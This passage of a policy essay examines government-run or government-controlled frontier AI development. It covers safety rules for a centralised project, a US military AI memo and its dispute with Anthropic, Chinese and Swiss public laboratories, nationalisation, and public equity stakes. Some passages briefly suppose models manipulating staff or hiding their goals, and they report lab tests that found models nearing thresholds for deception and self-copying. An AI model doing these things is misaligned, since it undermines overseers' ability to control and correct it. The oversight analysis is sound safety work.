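One step in that judgement is less convincing now. Forethought considered it fairly feasible to regulate harmful racing between Western companies. In the two years since, the United States has produced a voluntary review and a voluntary accord, and developers have slowed mostly when their own systems failed. If companies keep racing without binding rules, the reduction in domestic racing becomes a larger benefit than Forethought allowed. Its argument about power does not depend on this and is as strong as before.

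In 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, described a "US National Project" as one of four possible futures. In it, the government races to build superintelligence and uses its lead to control AI development worldwide. The project would have to stay ahead, keep its models from being stolen, solve alignment in time, avoid provoking a war and use its power well. If each of these had an independent 80% chance, the chance of achieving all five would be only about a third. Barnett and Scher prefer an international halt, with governments first building the legal and technical means to stop dangerous training. That would require more cooperation than states have shown so far. Both plans look unlikely to work, so the choice depends on which seems to have the better chance.

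### Safety rules inside a government project

The danger of a public project would depend partly on its internal rules. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US government should centralise development, but asks what would reduce the risk if it did. One advantage over companies, according to the report, is that a government project could set a single list of dangerous capabilities that trigger a pause, without the risk that a less careful domestic company would gain by ignoring it. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor got ahead.

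Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the technical staff be able to stop a training run at once, just as anyone on Toyota's production line can halt it by pulling a cord. One designated person would carry out the pause and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board with authority from Congress would make the final decision. The President could also order a halt.

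The board would review the project at several checkpoints, including before training starts, before staff use the model internally and before the model receives new permissions. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to continue, and a supermajority would have to agree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designers to show that a large meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The hypothetical developer with a 10% chance of catastrophe over 20 years runs a risk of about 1 in 200 a year, 50 times that limit. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

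These rules would have to work for staff who care about their careers. Suppose 2,000 staff could each stop the training, and each did so by mistake once every five years. That would be 400 pauses a year, and at an hour each the project would lose about 17 days. The loss is small compared with the harm from an undetected fault, but managers with a launch date would notice it, and staff would soon learn whether stopping the training had helped or hurt the last person who tried. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this, and writes that organisations naturally favour people with less cautious views of the risk.

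The proposed remedy is a formal dissent process like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative would argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. American law already protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but a researcher who suspects a model of hiding its goals may be unable to show a danger that specific. The report cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

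For urgent warnings, the project could copy a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster reporting would have helped at Chernobyl, where the physicists' warning came three years before the accident. But it helps only when leaders want the news, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of being overtaken by an adversary may tempt a project to accept some risk of catastrophe. The report's rules work well when leaders don't know about a danger, but much less well when they know and go ahead anyway.

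### The American military as a customer

In 2025 and 2026 the US government mostly bought AI instead of building it. The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued three coordinated memos on 9 January 2026 that set a "wartime-speed" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) opens under a heading about accelerating "Military AI Dominance".

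Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth telling commanders in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This follows an instruction to treat the speed of learning and adoption as decisive, so "alignment" may mean either the behaviour of AI systems or agreement between the many offices that have to approve a new tool. The second reading is less alarming, but large organisations catch some faults by requiring other offices' approval. On either reading, the memo describes military AI as a race and tells commanders to accept more risk to win it.

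This is close to what Polborn's model predicts for a player who seeks victory rather than profit. It is also the opposite of the balancing that Lovely expected, at least within this department. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the official in charge of the department's research, has argued that the military used too little AI in the past. If he is right, some of the hurry corrects earlier overcaution. Much of the use is also ordinary. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, serves a workforce of three million, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and most of those people do not fight.

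The memo also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which soon led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company's military contract, signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Amodei refused, partly because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

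The government reasonably argued that elected leaders answer for how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier that can veto lawful uses takes some of that decision away from them. Hart and colleagues made a similar point when they favoured state control of the armed forces. But the private developer was more cautious about reliability than the government, and the government tried to punish it for that. Other developers could see that they might be punished for safety restrictions too. If the same officials had owned the laboratory, the disagreement would have been internal, and the public might never have heard of it.

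The voluntary review in the June 2026 order has the opposite effect, since it gives officials 30 days with a powerful model before its release. But the same government's January memo aimed to get new commercial models to the military within 30 days of their release, so a reviewer who found a serious fault would be delaying a system that colleagues were waiting to use. The review still has some value, because the military also suffers when a model misbehaves, but this conflict is a reason to assign it to officials whose superiors are not also the customer.

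### Public laboratories in China and Switzerland

A few public bodies do train models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, builds its own and publishes safety research. In late 2024 its researchers proposed that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The laboratory also tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as cyberattack, deception and copying themselves. None crossed its red lines, but some reasoning models reached its warning zone for deception or self-copying, and most models did so for persuasion.

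This counts against any claim that state laboratories ignore alignment. It shows that researchers look for dangerous behaviour, as a test report from Anthropic or OpenAI does, but not that the laboratory would stop if they found some. The laboratory is also behind the leading companies, so it has not had to choose whether to stop.

Public investment in a Chinese developer has not visibly produced the same attention to safety. Several city governments invested in Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave both Zhipu and the privately owned DeepSeek an F for safety. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and Chinese developers have less reason to publish voluntary promises because binding rules already apply to them.

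A state that defines safety could also count political control as safety spending. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so developers there have to spend effort on making models avoid forbidden political subjects. That work would make models do what the state wants, which may differ from what the public wants, and would do little to stop them deceiving users. In a milder American version, an order of July 2025 required agencies to buy only models free of what it called ideological bias.

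Switzerland offers the most favourable example. Its public universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Sanders and Schneier praise it as the best alternative to both private profit and authoritarian control. They say its developers used only properly licensed data, existing public computers and renewable hydropower. The team also published the training data and code, so outside researchers can trace a fault in the model back to the data, which they can't do with the leading commercial models.

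The Swiss gave up little to make Apertus safe, however. It is far less capable than the leading systems, nobody was racing them to build it, and no general or minister needed it by a certain date. Its openness would also be harder to defend in a frontier model, because anyone who downloaded a dangerous one could remove its safeguards. Apertus shows that a public developer can be careful when little depends on speed, and it gives researchers a good model for experiments. But it is weak evidence of how a government would act if it believed the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest.

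The United States may soon provide a harder test. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to build an AI platform for science using its national laboratories' computers and data, with help from private companies. The department has long experience with dangerous technology because some of its laboratories design nuclear weapons. It also has to pay for cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site.

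### Buying a whole company

Nationalising an existing developer would be the quickest way to create a frontier state laboratory. The government could then stop a training run without having to persuade shareholders, keep the researchers on salary through a two-year wait, and avoid releasing anything just to satisfy investors. A company that answers to stock market investors, as Anthropic now does, could hardly promise the same.

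The purchase price would give officials a new reason to hurry AI development. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Buying the hypothetical $850 billion developer would cost about 2.7% of US GDP. The government would own a valuable company in return, but the price would include the profits that investors expected from fast growth. If officials then slowed the company down, they would have to explain to voters why it was now worth much less.

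The people who know how to train frontier models might also leave, because most American civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers can make. The nuclear weapons programme dealt with this problem by hiring contractors to run its laboratories, and Congress could do the same for AI. Private managers would then run the AI laboratory under a government promise to cover their liabilities. The Rocky Flats weapons plant polluted parts of Colorado under the same arrangement.

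The US government may be able to take control of AI developers without buying them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the President compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct the supply of essential materials. On a literal reading, the government could use the act to claim enough computing power to make large private training runs impossible, although lawyers disagree on whether courts would allow this. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. A developer could remain privately owned while officials set its deadlines, and its shareholders would bear part of the cost if officials rushed the work.

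### When the regulator shares the profit

A small public stake, like the 5% of OpenAI that the company reportedly discussed giving the US government, avoids most of these difficulties. It would give taxpayers part of the gains if AI makes a few companies extremely rich. Victims could still sue, since the developer would remain a company without sovereign immunity. The danger is that the government would earn money from the industry whose speed it is supposed to limit.

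Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $20 billion but save its owners $8.5 billion in expected losses, leaving them $11.5 billion worse off. It would also spare other Americans $12.5 billion of expected harm, so a government that counted all of this would impose the rule even if it owned the whole company. But suppose the officials in charge give full weight to the treasury's losses and only a tenth of the proper weight to the harm, since nobody will see the disaster they prevent. They would then value the avoided harm at $1.25 billion. They would still impose the rule if the government owned 5% of the company, because the treasury would lose only about $0.6 billion. They would reject it if the government owned more than about 11%, because the treasury's loss would then exceed $1.25 billion.

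If officials cared as little about the treasury's money as about the harm, they would impose the rule at any level of ownership. The conflict of interest therefore arises only if dividends are easier to notice than avoided disasters, which is probably true because dividends appear in the budget every year.

The concern is practical, because the US government has already arranged to earn money from chip sales it had blocked on national security grounds. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. In August it let the sales resume, and Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25%. Officials also gave other reasons, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the money may not have been the deciding reason.

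The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes in Volkswagen, and employees' representatives fill half of the company's supervisory board. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia had found the gap between test and road emissions. Neither the state government nor the workers' representatives had exposed the cheating.

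Later that year the state's premier, Stephan Weil, sent Volkswagen a draft of a speech about the scandal before he gave it, and the company suggested changes. His office said it had shared the draft to check facts and legal risks. Part-ownership did not prevent enforcement. In 2018 prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1 billion, which went into the state's own budget. Private carmakers also cheated on emissions, and the case cannot show that public ownership caused the fraud. It does show that a public shareholder and workers on the board can both fail to notice a product that behaves well only during tests.

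A government could control a developer without taking a share of its profits. In June 2025 the United States received a "golden share" in US Steel, which pays no dividends but lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. An equivalent for AI could let a public body stop a training run while giving it no share of the profits from continuing it. But in September 2025 the government used its influence to make US Steel abandon a plan to wind down work at a plant in Illinois. Officials used the power to save jobs that voters could see, and there is no reason to expect a veto over AI to be free of the same political pressure.

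The government could separate its roles as shareholder and regulator. One agency could hold the shares and pay the income into a fund that Congress could not spend on current programmes, while a regulator whose leaders serve long fixed terms, as in the US Navy's reactor office, set the safety rules. Paying the dividends directly to citizens would be more popular but might make voters less cautious. Five per cent of an $850 billion company is worth about $125 for each American, too little to change many votes. A much larger stake would give voters a financial reason to oppose delays. That could weaken their opposition to reckless development, which is one of the few advantages a state has over a company.
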